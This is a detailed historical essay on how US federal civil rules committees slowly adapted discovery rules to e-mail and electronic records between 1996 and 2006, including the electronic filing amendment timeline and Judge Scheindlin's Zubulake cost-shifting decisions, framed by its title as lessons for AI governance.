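# How American Court Rulemakers Adapted to Electronic Information, and What AI Governance Can Learn

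## How American court rules are made and why computer records strained them

The federal courts of the United States follow written rules of procedure. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern lawsuits over matters such as contracts, injuries and discrimination, and separate sets govern criminal cases, bankruptcies, appeals and evidence. Committees of judges, lawyers and law professors, rather than Congress, normally write these rules through a slow public process that dates in outline to 1934. Between 1996 and 2015, the civil rules committee had to decide how a procedure designed for paper should treat e-mail, databases and backup tapes. It produced one set of amendments in 2006 and had to redo an important part of them in 2015. The evidence rules committee is now working on material that AI systems generate, and expert bodies outside the courts are writing rules for the capabilities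 of AI systems.

### Discovery and the duty to keep evidence

Suppose a farmer believes that a weedkiller ruined a wheat crop, and sues the manufacturer. Any proof is in the manufacturer's files, which hold test results, complaints from other farmers, and memos between chemists. The farmer can demand these files during discovery, a stage before trial that the lawyers run mostly without a judge. They request documents, send written questions that the other side must answer under oath, question witnesses in person, and can subpoena people outside the suit. The manufacturer has the same rights against the farmer. Each side searches its own files, usually at its own expense, and must hand over what fits the request even if it loses the case as a result. The main exception is privilege, which protects certain confidential communications, especially those between client and lawyer.

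This is much broader than what most other countries allow. Under the American rules of the early 2000s, a party could demand anything relevant to either side's claim or defence, even material that could not be used at trial, if it seemed likely to lead to evidence that could. The farmer did not need to know that a particular memo existed and could ask for all documents about tests on wheat. German and French courts generally order a party to produce only documents that the opponent can identify, and the judge controls the gathering of evidence.

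Discovery in American courts was once narrow too. The committee that oversees all the federal court rules described discovery before 1938 as "extremely limited" in its September 2005 report to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body. The first civil rules took effect in 1938 and broadened discovery, and amendments in 1946 and 1970 broadened it further. Richard Marcus, a law professor who later advised the civil rules committee on computer records, calls the 1938 provisions revolutionary (Marcus, in *Reform Through Rulemaking?*) and regards 1970 as the high-water mark. The rulemakers then spent thirty years trying to limit discovery, with amendments in 1980, 1983, 1993 and 2000. Lawyers criticized every round, some because they thought it went too far and others because they thought it did not go far enough.

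Those fights are heated partly because much of American law on discrimination, fraud and competition depends on injured people suing, and they often start with little evidence of their own. *E-Discovery Today* (Milberg LLP and Hausfeld LLP, 2011), written by two law firms that represent plaintiffs, defends discovery as a way of deciding cases on the merits instead of by gamesmanship, though defendants who pay for the searches tend to disagree.

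A right to demand documents does little good if the other side has already destroyed them. Judges therefore developed a duty to preserve evidence, mostly through their decisions rather than the written rules. A party must take reasonable steps to preserve material once it knows or should know that the material matters to a lawsuit that is under way or reasonably likely. The duty can begin well before anyone files a suit; a letter from the farmer's lawyer threatening to sue may be enough. A company does not have to keep every document, but its lawyers will usually send out a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting whatever the case may require. If a party loses evidence it should have kept, which lawyers call spoliation, the judge may punish it, in serious cases by telling jurors to assume that the lost material was bad for that party.

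### From suggestion to rule

The Rules Enabling Act of 1934 lets the Supreme Court make procedural rules for the lower federal courts. These rules have the force of law and displace earlier statutes that conflict with them, but they may not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right" (statute quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Promulgating Procedural Rules For the United States District Courts*). The justices leave the drafting to a committee. *The Continuing Gloom About Federal Judicial Rulemaking*, by the law professor Freer (2013), describes this as Congress delegating a legislative job to the Court and the Court delegating it again.

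Five advisory committees draft the appellate, bankruptcy, civil, criminal and evidence rules, one committee for each set. Anyone may send them a suggestion. An advisory committee usually meets twice a year, so a suggestion can wait up to six months for its first discussion. The committee may accept, defer or reject it, and may reject even a good idea that is not important enough to justify an amendment. If the committee goes ahead, its reporter, a law professor, drafts the text and a Committee Note, the official explanation that courts later use to interpret the rule. This stage has no deadline, and a contested proposal can remain in it for years.

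Judges hold most of the seats on the rules committees. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Agenda* (2004) lists fourteen members for October of that year: seven federal judges, one state supreme court justice, four practising lawyers, a law school dean and an official of the Department of Justice. The Standing Committee, which reviews the work of all five advisory committees, had thirteen members the following June in much the same proportions. Four former committee chairs recall in *They Were Meant for Each Other* (Kravitz, Levi and colleagues, 2013) that the first civil rules committee, which the Supreme Court appointed in 1935, had no judges. Some critics object to the present balance. The 2004 committee had no seat for anyone who ran computer systems, and got its technical knowledge from specialists at conferences.

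Once an advisory committee has a draft, it needs the Standing Committee's permission to publish it. Under the U.S. Courts' *Procedures Governing the Rulemaking Process*, the public then has at least six months to comment, although the Standing Committee can shorten this for an urgent rule. The advisory committee also holds public hearings if enough people ask to speak. After the comment period, the advisory committee takes a month or two to reconsider the draft, and may have to publish it for comment again if it changes substantially. The Standing Committee normally votes in June, and the Judicial Conference, a body of 27 federal judges chaired by the Chief Justice, normally votes in September. The Supreme Court then has until 1 May to adopt the rule and send it to Congress, which has at least seven months to reject, change or delay it. If Congress does nothing, the rule takes effect on 1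 December.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says in its *Overview for the Bench, Bar, and Public* that a suggestion usually takes two to three years to become a rule. For a rule to take effect in a given December, the Standing Committee must approve it in June of the previous year, so the six-month comment period must begin by about the October before that. The process therefore takes a little over two years at minimum from publication, plus the time spent drafting.

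The later stages of rulemaking are usually a formality, but not always. Kravitz and colleagues mention a proposal to bring back twelve-member juries in civil trials, which the Judicial Conference rejected after both the civil rules committee and the Standing Committee had approved it by wide margins. Congress altered a criminal rule in September 1994, before letting it take effect that December; the notes in CounselStack's *28 U.S.C. Chapter 131*, an online copy of the statute, give the wording.

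### Twenty-eight months for an uncontested rule

A 2004 request for an amendment shows how fast rulemaking can go when few people object. The federal courts were then introducing an online system for filing court papers. The rules allowed a court to "permit" electronic filing, and some courts doubted that this wording let them require it. On 2 August Judge John Lungstrum, writing for the Judicial Conference (2004) committee that deals with court administration, asked the chair of the Standing Committee for an expedited amendment. The judiciary was short of money and expected electronic filing to save a good deal.

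| Date | What happened | Months since the request (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2004 | Judge Lungstrum asks for the rule | 0 |
| 28–29 October 2004 | Civil Rules Advisory Committee votes to publish a draft | 3 |
| 10 November 2004 | Comment period opens | 3 |
| 15 February 2005 | Comment period closes | 6 |
| 14–15 April 2005 | Advisory committee revises the draft | 8 |
| 15–16 June 2005 | Standing Committee approves | 10 |
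| 20 September 2005 | Judicial Conference approves | 14 |
| 12 April 2006 | Supreme Court adopts the rule and sends it to Congress | 20 |
| 1 December 2006 | Rule takes effect | 28 |

The proposed amendment to Rule 5(e) did little more than add the words "or require" to an existing sentence. According to the Civil Rules Advisory Committee's *Minutes* (2004), the vote to publish it was unanimous, and 31 of the country's 94 federal districts already required electronic filing for everything. Someone at the meeting asked whether Congress could act sooner. Others answered that Congress might impose a single national mandate and cut off useful local experiments, and that publishing the draft would embolden the remaining courts anyway. Acker (2005), a trial judge in Alabama, found the exercise odd. He asked in *Comment on Proposed Amendment to Rule 5(e), Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* whether,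 if most courts already did this, the judges wanted to admit that they were "violating the law".

Public comment still changed the text. The committee had left exceptions to local discretion, but the American Bar Association and others worried about people without computers. In April the committee added that a court could require electronic filing only if it allowed reasonable exceptions. The Civil Rules Advisory Committee's *Minutes* (2005) record that members avoided the phrase "reasonably accommodate" because it might bring in arguments from disability law. Two months later the Standing Committee, formally the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, approved the rule by voice vote without objection (*Minutes*, 2005).

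More than seventeen of the twenty-eight months came after that vote. The Judicial Conference approved the rules in September (Judicial Conference (2005)), and they went to the Supreme Court in November (Federal Rulemaking's *Proposed Amendments Submitted to the Supreme Court*). Chief Justice Roberts (2006) sent them to Congress the next April. On 30 November the head of the courts' administrative office told all federal judges that Congress had taken no action and that the rules would take effect the next day (Duff (2006), in *Amendments to the Rules of Practice, Procedure, and Evidence*).

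Expediting the rule shortened the comment period by three months and probably brought the rule into effect a year earlier. A full six-month period would have ended in May 2005, after the advisory committee's spring meeting and only weeks before the Standing Committee's June meeting. Missing the June meeting would have delayed the rule until December 2007.

Rulemakers can act faster by issuing interim rules, though these are not national rules. A new bankruptcy statute was due to take effect in October 2005, too soon for the ordinary process. The Standing Committee wrote interim rules, a small executive committee approved their distribution on the Judicial Conference's behalf, and each court could adopt them by its own order. Public comment on a permanent version would follow in 2006.

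The rule delay is the time between the first report of a problem to the rulemakers and the day a rule takes effect. For electronic filing, an easy case, it was 28 months.

### What computers changed

Electronic discovery, or e-discovery, is the discovery of what the rules have since 2006 called electronically stored information (ESI). Before then, the rulemakers had last adjusted discovery to information technology in 1970. By 2004 they had settled on three ways in which computer records differed from paper, which the 2005 report to the Judicial Conference sets out.

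Large organisations were storing information in terabytes, each equivalent to about 500 million typewritten pages, and some received 250 to 300 million e-mails a month. A lawyer who read a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over four thousand years to read one terabyte. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, since a good part of any real terabyte is images, software and duplicates. But the old method, in which junior lawyers opened boxes and read the contents, was unworkable for even a small fraction of that volume.

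**Constant change.** Paper in a cabinet stays as it is until somebody moves or destroys it, but computers overwrite old data automatically, and merely switching one on or off can alter what it stores. Backup tapes caused the most trouble. A company copies its systems to tape in case of disaster, keeps each tape for a while, and then records over it, which is sensible but regularly destroys evidence. For the manufacturer in the weedkiller case, preserving paper mostly meant telling people not to shred it. Preserving e-mail might mean paying to interrupt a process the whole company relied on, before anyone knew which tapes mattered. Electronic information was also hard to get rid of. A deleted file often survives on the disk until new data overwrites it, so an opponent could ask for deleted files too.

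Unlike a memo, a database may be unreadable without the program that created it. It may store test results as rows of codes, where a "3" in the seventh column stands for "crop failed." The report gives the example of legacy data, left over from systems a company no longer uses, which the company may have no practical way to read. So the parties now had to argue about the format for handing over information, a question that rarely came up when they could photocopy paper records.

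The volume of computer records also created a problem that the committees could not fully fix. Before handing over documents, lawyers read them to take out the privileged ones. If they missed one, the other side could argue that the client had given up privilege for every document on the same subject. Careful lawyers could mostly avoid such mistakes with boxes of paper, but some were almost inevitable with millions of e-mails, and the fear of making them made the reading slower and more expensive.

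A national rule that an accidental disclosure does not forfeit the privilege was the obvious remedy, but the rulemakers had no power to make one. Under the Rules Enabling Act, a rule that creates, abolishes or modifies an evidentiary privilege takes effect only if Congress approves it by an act, whereas other rules take effect if Congress does nothing. The provision dates from the 1970s, when the Supreme Court sent Congress draft evidence rules that listed the privileges federal courts would recognise. Congress rejected the list and reserved later changes to privilege for itself. The restriction also has a basis in principle, because privilege affects what people feel free to tell a lawyer long before any lawsuit exists, and so looks more like a substantive right than court procedure. In 2006 the civil rules committee therefore created only a procedure for claiming a document back, and left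 it to existing law whether the privilege had survived the mistake.

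## Why national rules on electronic discovery took ten years, 1996 to 2006

Before 2006 the federal rules had no specific term for e-mail. A lawyer who wanted another company's messages requested them under Rule 34, which covers requests for documents, and relied on the words "data compilations", which rulemakers had added to the definition of a document in 1970. The 1970 amendment also let parties send requests without a judge's approval. Until then, a party had to ask the judge first and show good cause, as the committee's reporter, Edward Cooper, recalls in a memorandum reprinted in the Civil Rules Advisory Committee's *Conference on Discovery* (1997).

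The new words suited the computers of the day, large machines that held records such as accounts and payrolls. Judges generally decided that the words also covered later technology. In 1985 a federal judge in Utah observed that most lawsuits already involved discovery of something on a computer. In 1995 a federal court in New York, in a dispute between the companies behind the board games Anti-Monopoly and Monopoly, called it "black letter law that computerized data is discoverable if relevant". Black letter law means settled law, and lawyers often quoted the line.

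Scheindlin and Rabkin (2000), in *Electronic Discovery in Federal Civil Litigation*, doubted that the 1970 wording of Rule 34 had fully settled the matter. Shira Scheindlin was a federal trial judge in Manhattan, and Jeffrey Rabkin was her former law clerk. The decided cases, they noted, were about e-mail and program files, but computers also create data automatically, such as temporary files, cookies and stored copies of web pages. The 1970 wording did not make clear whether such data counts as a "document", or whether someone who has deleted a file still "possesses" it. Scheindlin and Rabkin did not call the rules obsolete, but they proposed two small changes to the text of Rule 34 and asked for a serious debate about the rest. Allen Black, a Philadelphia lawyer whom they quote, was harsher. He had told the rules committee in December 1998 that Rule 34's attempt to cover electronic information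 was "so awkward and convoluted as to be almost completely opaque".

### When the committee first heard

By then the committee had been hearing complaints for some time, though accounts differ on when they began. The September 2005 report to the Judicial Conference dates the first warning to "a discovery conference in 1996". *E-Discovery beyond the Federal Rules* (Marcus, 2008) dates it to early 1997, and Marcus was there as the committee's special reporter on discovery. The committee's papers favour the later date.

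On 17 and 18 October 1996 the Civil Rules Advisory Committee approved a broad review of discovery. According to its minutes (1996), members discussed time limits for depositions, the experience of various states and, at one observer's urging, abolishing discovery altogether, but not computers. They did appoint a technology group, but its job was to help the courts move off paper. The review's first conference with lawyers took place in San Francisco on 16 January 1997. E-mail came up only in passing, when one lawyer worried that people could alter their messages. When a judge asked each of the sixteen invited lawyers for the one change they would most like, several wanted shorter depositions and none mentioned computers. Marcus's list of twelve reform ideas, circulated in June, did not cover the subject, and neither did the agenda for a much larger conference at Boston College in September.

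The lawyers must have become more vocal during that year. Marcus remembers them telling the committee that it was fighting the last war and that "the real discovery issue is email". At the October 1997 meeting of the Civil Rules Advisory Committee, the discovery subcommittee pointed out that electronic storage and files that survived erasure could make it hard to say which documents a party had.

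The 2005 report probably misdates the review's first conference to the year the review began. The rules took a little over ten years counting from the start of the review, or nine and a quarter counting from the Boston conference.

### From the 2000 amendments to the 2006 rules

The subcommittee had heard about the problem but did not make it a priority. In *Santa Barbara meeting*, Marcus (1997) listed the topics for its next session, with "Electronic materials" last, under a heading for subjects "not assigned for present action". The subcommittee was busy with disclosure rules that varied by district, a time limit for depositions, and an old proposal to narrow what parties could ask for. Amendments on these subjects took effect in December 2000, and none dealt specifically with computers. Marcus recalls that a prominent Philadelphia lawyer (evidently Black) came to a hearing in Baltimore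 to complain about the gap.

Once that package was finished, the committee began working seriously on electronic discovery. In January 2000 Marcus and the committee's chair held an open-microphone session with leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section. Marcus guessed that many of them represented large corporations. Several wanted a rule stating plainly that e-mail was open to discovery because, as they put it, "I can't get my clients to take this discovery seriously." Many asked the committee to tell them exactly what to do.

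By October 2000 the committee had several ideas for rules. Parties would discuss electronic material early, and would not have to produce data that was very hard to reach unless a judge ordered it. Rules might also cover the format for handing data over, the duty to preserve it, who paid, and accidental disclosure of privileged material. On 27 October the committee put these ideas to a small conference at Brooklyn Law School. Marcus sums up the participants' advice as "Back off." They said the problems were not yet acute enough to justify rules, and that these ideas did not look promising anyway.

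The committee did, for almost two years. In September 2002 it wrote to about 250 lawyers around the country, chosen because they taught courses on electronic discovery or had some other connection with it, to ask whether rules would be a good idea. Marcus addressed the letter to "E-Discovery Enthusiasts". About a dozen replied. Some of the replies were thoughtful, but they gave the committee little mandate for national rules.

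The committee still went ahead. Its discovery subcommittee reported in April 2003, and the full committee endorsed the report and told the subcommittee to continue, according to a Federalist Society article. Cortese (2003) reports in *Development of New Federal "E-Discovery" Rules Advancing* that by the end of October the members were debating a "first cut" of specific amendments. Cortese was a Washington lawyer who specialised in advocacy on court rules and had been watching the committee's meetings since at least 1996.

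In February 2004 the committee brought judges, lawyers and technical specialists to Fordham Law School in New York for two days. Judge Lee Rosenthal, who by then chaired the committee, opened by saying, "We don't know" (transcript in Judicial Conference, *Conference on Electronic Discovery*, 2004). She meant that the members did not know how well the existing rules were working or whether new ones could fix any problems. After seven years, the work sped up considerably. Rosenthal reported to the Standing Committee on 17 May that the subcommittee had met again in March and the full committee in April (*Report of the Civil Rules Advisory Committee*, 2004). The draft amendments came out for public comment in August.

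A printed draft drew far more response than the earlier letter asking lawyers whether they wanted rules, which had received a dozen answers. Seventy-four witnesses testified at three public hearings, and another 180 comments came in writing. Marcus reports more than 250 comments, probably counting witnesses and written comments together. So many people asked to speak that the committee added a day of hearings in Washington. After the hearings, it revised the most criticized parts of the draft. The amendments then advanced alongside the electronic filing rule, and both took effect on 1 December 2006.

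### Ideas that the committee turned down

In the late 1990s, a number of people told the committee that it should somehow declare e-mail off limits to discovery. The suggestion looks strange now, but it had some logic. People typed e-mails about as casually as they talked on the telephone, and a company does not have to hand over conversations that nobody recorded.

But e-mail was already important evidence in lawsuits. The exhibits in the Microsoft competition trial included a quarrel by e-mail between Bill Gates and the head of Intel, and Scheindlin and Rabkin mention a sexual harassment case that settled after the plaintiff found a crude message about her from the company president to the head of personnel. An exemption would have kept such messages from the other side, and would have covered more information every year. In 1997 one commentator estimated that 30 per cent of the information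 that went into business computers never appeared on paper. By 2004 people were saying that more than 90 per cent of business information existed only in electronic form, a figure Marcus repeated at Fordham while wondering how anyone had measured it. Even if the true share was much lower, a rule exempting e-mail from December 2000 onwards would soon have protected much of what large companies wrote down.

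Some lawyers hoped the committee would prescribe a precise procedure for electronic discovery, and perhaps endorse a particular computer program. The committee could not reasonably endorse a commercial product, and it did not know enough to choose one. A program picked in 2000 might also have been obsolete by the time the rule took effect, and the rule would have remained in force for years after that.

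Rule 34 already contained a dated term, "phonorecord." Myles Lynk, the law professor who chaired the discovery subcommittee, told the Fordham conference that he asked his students each year whether they knew the word, and that fewer did each time. A consultant warned Black over lunch that backup tapes would be gone in five years and that no rule should mention them.

Black proposed basing the rule on cost. A party should routinely hand over whatever it could retrieve with reasonable effort, and some other test should apply to anything harder to reach. Judges could then decide what counted as reasonable as the equipment changed. The committee took much the same approach in 2006.

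In 1996 Cooper also considered a suggestion to cap the number of documents or pages a party could demand, but called it unworkable because the person asking cannot know how many pages there are. He was thinking of paper, and for a database it would also have been hard to define a page.

### Whether the rules needed changing at all

The rulemakers were slow partly because the complaints sounded familiar. Since the 1970s lawyers had been saying that discovery cost too much and turned up too little. Photocopiers and word processors had changed litigation without any particular change to the rules. Since 1983 judges had also been able to limit discovery when its burden outweighed its likely benefit, a principle now called proportionality. At Fordham, Marcus read out a recent opinion in which a judge thought this power might be enough to reach a fair result.

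The fullest version of the argument is in *Rulemaking and E-Discovery* (Black, Heckman and colleagues, 2004), a panel discussion from the second day of that conference. Thomas Wells, a practising lawyer, thought the committee should follow the physicians' maxim and do no harm. He would have told the parties to discuss electronic discovery at the start of a case and left the rest to judges' orders in individual cases. He argued that best practice changed too quickly for a rule, and that bar associations could revise their guidelines much faster. He was also sure that nobody could ever destroy electronic data, although backup systems were recording over it every week. Wells thought altered evidence, such as a doctored digital photograph, would be the bigger problem in the long run, and the evidence rules committee has since had to consider it too.

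Carol Hansen Posegate, an Illinois lawyer who had served on the civil rules committee in the 1990s, doubted that the problem was widespread. Conferences focused on cases with millions of documents, but the typical docket had only two or three of those and many ordinary ones, such as a single employee suing over treatment at work. She thought younger lawyers, who had grown up with computers, would not need definitions. Judges could already punish a party that destroyed evidence, and she preferred to leave such decisions to their discretion.

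Carol Heckman had agreed about discretion when she was a magistrate judge, one of the federal judges who handle many day-to-day discovery disputes. She changed her mind after returning to practice. A judge sees a dispute after the facts are in, but a company has to decide what to keep years earlier, by guessing what a lawsuit will be about. She told the panel that the decisions on lost evidence were "all over the place" and that some courts had punished honest mistakes. Her clients therefore kept far more than they needed to. She wanted a rule protecting companies that had made reasonable choices. Posegate replied that a rule specific enough to give a client that comfort would have to cover almost every circumstance, and that trying to write one might be dangerous.

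Black said he usually came to such meetings to oppose new rules, but this time he was embarrassed that the country's leading procedural rules hardly seemed to acknowledge that computers existed. Heckman saw no point in changing only the definition, since every lawyer she knew already wrote requests that covered electronic data. Black had thought so too until the day before, when he heard that 65 per cent of companies in a survey left out electronic information when they told staff to keep evidence for a lawsuit.

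He was repeating a figure from another session and gave no details of the survey, so it may not deserve much weight. But it matches what the American Bar Association's lawyers had told the committee in 2000 about clients who would not take the subject seriously. The courts had settled years earlier that computer data was discoverable, but apparently many people who ran companies did not know this, unlike those who read court decisions. On that view, the main use of new wording was to inform them of the existing law.

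Lynk, who moderated, preferred to ask whether a national rule would be helpful rather than necessary, because in a sense no rule is ever necessary. Courts would go on deciding cases without one, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind any other judge, and at least four districts had already written their own rules. Some lawyers still wanted to know whether new rules were necessary. Noyes, in *Request to testify at Civil Rules Hearing in San Francisco*, told the committee of a forthcoming article on whether e-discovery was, in the words of its title, "So Different That It Requires New Discovery Rules".

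### Where the time went

Counting from the start of the discovery review, the ten years divide as follows.

| Period | Months | What the committee was doing |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996 to January 2000 | 39 | Reviewing discovery in general, with computers off the main agenda |
| January to October 2000 | 9 | Studying electronic discovery and drawing up ideas |
| October 2000 to September 2002 | 23 | Holding back after the Brooklyn conference |
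| September 2002 to August 2004 | 23 | Consulting and drafting |
| August 2004 to December 2006 | 28 | Taking comments, obtaining approvals and waiting for 1 December |

The fixed steps explain less than a quarter of the total. The amendments took 28 months from publication onwards, as long as the electronic filing rule took from the first request to the end, and fuller agreement would have saved little of that time. The steps also caused delay indirectly, because a committee that needs years to make a rule, and years more to repair it, has good reason to hesitate before starting.

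Marcus attributes the omission from the 2000 amendments to the subject's unfamiliarity and to technology that was changing as the committee studied it. Both are fair explanations for the 1990s. Lawyers described their problems vigorously but had few specific ideas about what to do, and a committee of judges and lawyers was not going to devise solutions by itself. I doubt they explain much after October 2000. By then the committee had its list, and Marcus observes that it corresponds closely to what became law in 2006. The technology kept changing over those six years, but the list changed little. That supports Black, who told the panel that fast change was a reason to write general rules rather than none.

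The long pause from 2000 to 2002 came from a lack of agreement on whether to act and what to do. The committee had recently struggled with divisive proposals. Of the four it published in August 1995, only one, a modest change to admiralty procedure, had reached the Supreme Court by October 1996. Its new chair, Judge Paul Niemeyer, concluded that a proposal that sharply divided identifiable groups might not be the fair balance its drafters had intended. He also warned that frequent rule changes imposed burdens of their own.

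Electronic discovery was likely to divide people in this way, since large organisations hold most of the data and individuals often request it. In May 2004 the trial lawyers' association PaTLA reported in *Proposed changes to federal electronic discovery rules* (2004) that the new proposals had split plaintiffs' lawyers from defendants' lawyers. Marcus had raised a related suspicion at Fordham, that some people who had failed in earlier rounds to make the requesting party pay for document searches might now see computers as another way to do so.

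By 2005 the Department of Justice, which both brings and defends lawsuits, supported the amendments, as did several bar groups. The advisory committee voted unanimously for most of the amendments, but two members opposed each of the most disputed parts, those on hard-to-reach data and on sanctions for lost data.

### What the wait gained and what it cost

If the committee had acted in 1997, it would have been choosing among ideas such as the e-mail exemption. It would probably have rejected that one, but it had little better to put in its place. Waiting gave judges, including Scheindlin in the *Zubulake* decisions, time to work out answers in real disputes, and the committee could then borrow those answers. The committee told the Judicial Conference that its rule on hard-to-reach data put into writing what experienced courts and parties already did. Companies changed too. Marcus found that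 corporations whose lawyers could not get them to care in 2000 were thoroughly alarmed by 2008.

The committee could also watch how local rules worked, and some judges saw no hurry to replace them. Judge Ronald Hedges regretted that the national committees thought there was "something evil" about three districts having separate rules.

The delay hurt people who had to litigate in the meantime. The committee told the Judicial Conference that decisions were inconsistent, that obligations varied between districts for no good local reason, and that the outcome could depend on where a case was heard. One corporate general counsel, quoted by Marcus, complained of one rule in Delaware and another in New Jersey. Heckman described clients who kept everything, a cost that would rarely show up in a court decision. Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects. Most of the testimony comes from lawyers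 for large companies, who had the most to gain from uniform rules, though the committee thought that small organisations and individuals suffered as well.

By Marcus's account, Texas adopted a rule on electronic discovery in 1996, before the federal review had properly begun, which suggests that an early rule was possible. Nathan Hecht, one of the judges who had worked on the Texas rule, later sat on the federal committee. The committee heard that no court had yet had to interpret the rule. Marcus took this as a possible sign of success, though it could equally mean that few people used the rule.

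The delay up to October 2000 is fairly easy to defend, but the later delay is harder to justify. If the committee had ignored the advice from Brooklyn and published its ideas in August 2001, and the remaining steps had taken the same 28 months, the rules would have taken effect in December 2003, three years earlier than they did. The committee could also have split the package and first put forward the requirement that parties discuss electronic material at the outset, though it would then have had to amend the rules twice. Almost nobody objected to that requirement. Black called it "almost a no-brainer", Wells saw no harm in it, and the committee approved it unanimously in 2005. Extra thought was more likely to help with the dispute over sanctions for lost data, but the extra years did not settle it, and the rulemakers replaced that part of the 2006 amendments in 2015.

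## What courts and private groups did in the meantime: the Zubulake decisions, local rules and the Sedona Principles

Before the civil rules committee acted, judges still had to rule when one side wanted e-mail from old backup tapes and the other objected to the cost. Under the existing rules, they presumed that whoever held the documents would pay to produce them, but they could protect a party from "undue burden or expense". Each judge had to decide how to apply these rules to backup tapes. The most influential answers came from Shira Scheindlin, the Manhattan trial judge who had called for a debate on Rule 34 in 2000. Between May 2003 and July 2004 she wrote five opinions, known as *Zubulake I* to *Zubulake V*, on discovery in a single employment case.

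### A dispute over backup tapes

Laura Zubulake joined the investment bank UBS Warburg in August 1999 as a senior salesperson on its Asian equities desk. When the desk's manager left in December 2000, the bank brought in Matthew Chapin without considering her for the job. She alleged that Chapin belittled her, made sexist remarks and seated her apart from the other senior salespeople. UBS's later defence, as Scheindlin (2003) summarised it in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, was that Chapin had "treated everyone equally badly". In August 2001 Zubulake filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints. The bank dismissed her that October, and she sued the following February.

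Zubulake asked for every document about communications between UBS employees concerning her. The bank handed over about 100 pages of e-mail and insisted that was everything. But she had kept about 450 pages, so UBS employees had evidently deleted many e-mails.

UBS kept e-mail in three places. Its live system held whatever employees had not deleted. Optical disks held the messages that traders exchanged with outsiders, and anyone with a password could search them by keyword. Backup tapes held copies of everything on the servers at the end of each day, week and month, and the bank kept the monthly tapes for three years. To read a tape, a technician had to restore the whole server copy to a hard drive, extract one employee's mail and convert it to another format, which took about five days. Ninety-four tapes seemed to hold relevant messages. UBS estimated that restoring them would cost $175,000,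 not including lawyers' review, and wanted Zubulake to pay.

Many judges had assumed that discovery was burdensome whenever it involved computers. Scheindlin thought this made no sense, because a computer can search its own files far faster than a paralegal can read through boxes. For her, the expense depended mainly on how hard the data was to reach. She took five kinds of storage from the technical literature:

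- active data, such as files on a hard drive
- near-line data, on disks or tapes that a robotic arm loads when someone asks for them
- offline archives, on labelled disks or tapes on a shelf
- backup tapes
- erased, fragmented or damaged files

She called the first three accessible because they could be read without being rebuilt, even if someone had to fetch them from a shelf. Backup tapes and erased files were inaccessible because they had to be restored first. The party holding accessible data would always pay to produce it, and a judge could consider shifting the cost only when the data was inaccessible. UBS therefore had to search its live system and optical disks at its own expense, and the dispute narrowed to the tapes.

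The categories had flaws. Ordinary computers read fragmented files all the time without the user noticing, so fragmentation alone hardly makes a file inaccessible. A company also chooses where to store its messages, which gives it some control over whether they count as accessible. The 2006 amendments nevertheless adopted a similar distinction.

### Rowe's eight factors and Zubulake's seven

Both sides had asked Scheindlin to apply the test from *Rowe Entertainment v. William Morris Agency*, a 2002 case in which James Francis, a magistrate judge in her court, had listed eight factors for deciding who should pay to produce e-mail from backup tapes. Within a year, judges in New Jersey, Illinois and Louisiana were using his list or some version of it. Scheindlin noticed that all of these reported decisions had made the requesting party pay.

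A forthcoming treatise had explained why. Four of the eight factors will usually favour the party that holds the data: its reason for keeping the tapes, the benefit of the search to each side, the total cost, and the ability to control that cost. A judge who simply counts factors needs only one more to shift the cost to the other side. Francis had also given weight to the lack of evidence that the e-mails would be a "gold mine", but such evidence is hard to find before anyone has read them.

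Scheindlin worried that shifting costs routinely would cripple discrimination suits, since large companies were moving to entirely electronic records. She rewrote the test.

| *Rowe* factor (2002) | What became of it in *Zubulake I* (2003) | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the request | Merged with the next factor | 1 |
| Likelihood of finding critical information | How far the request is tailored to find relevant information | 1 |
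| Availability from other sources | Kept | 2 |
| Purpose for which the party keeps the data | Dropped | – |
| Benefit of the information to each side | Kept, as the least important | 7 |
| Total cost | Total cost compared with the amount in controversy | 3 |
| Each side's ability and incentive to control costs | Kept | 5 |
| Each side's resources | Total cost compared with each side's resources | 4 |
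| – | Importance of the issues at stake (added) | 6 |

The comparison with the amount in controversy probably mattered most. A $100,000 bill looks large by itself but may be modest in a case worth millions. Scheindlin dropped the purpose factor because a company's reason for keeping data does not affect how hard the data is to retrieve. She also told judges to use the order of the factors as a rough guide to their weight rather than count the factors up.

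Scheindlin then ordered a test to find out what the tapes held. A judge in Washington had done much the same in *McPeek v. Ashcroft* in 2001, ordering the Department of Justice to restore one official's e-mail for a single year. Scheindlin let Zubulake choose five tapes, told UBS to restore them at its own expense, and postponed the decision on the rest.

### What five tapes showed

Zubulake picked Chapin's emails from May to September 2001, the months around her complaint, for the search. In *Zubulake III* (July 2003), Scheindlin described what the search had produced.

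| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Tapes that UBS first thought relevant | 94 |
| Tapes that UBS still thought relevant after checking | 77 |
| Tapes restored | 5 |
| E-mails on those five tapes | 8,344 |
| E-mails after removing duplicates | 6,203 |
| E-mails containing "Laura", "Zubulake" or "LZ", duplicates included | 1,541 |
| E-mails that UBS handed over as relevant | about 600 |
| E-mails that Zubulake's lawyers chose to show the judge | 68 |

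The 600 e-mails ran to 853 pages, compared with the 100 pages that UBS had called complete. In one e-mail, Chapin suggested to a colleague how to phrase a complaint about Zubulake. A few hours later the colleague sent him a complaint in those exact words. Chapin had said under oath that he had not solicited it. But Scheindlin found nothing in the 68 e-mails showing that Chapin disliked Zubulake because she was a woman.

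The five tapes cost $19,003, of which $11,525 went to the outside firm that restored and searched them. The rest paid for lawyers and paralegals to review the results. At the same rate, the other 72 tapes would cost about $274,000, with about $166,000 going to restoration and searching and $108,000 to review. Zubulake estimated her damages at $15 million to $19 million if she won, while UBS put them at no more than $1.265 million. Restoring and searching the 72 tapes would cost about 1 per cent of the case's value by her lowest estimate, or 13 per cent by UBS's.

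The first four factors favoured Zubulake, though availability from other sources did so only slightly. Two were neutral, and only the least important one, the benefit to each side, favoured UBS. Scheindlin still made Zubulake pay a quarter of the restoration and search costs, because it was uncertain whether the tapes held direct evidence of discrimination. She said the percentage was a matter of judgment. Another judge could have applied the same seven factors and made Zubulake pay nothing.

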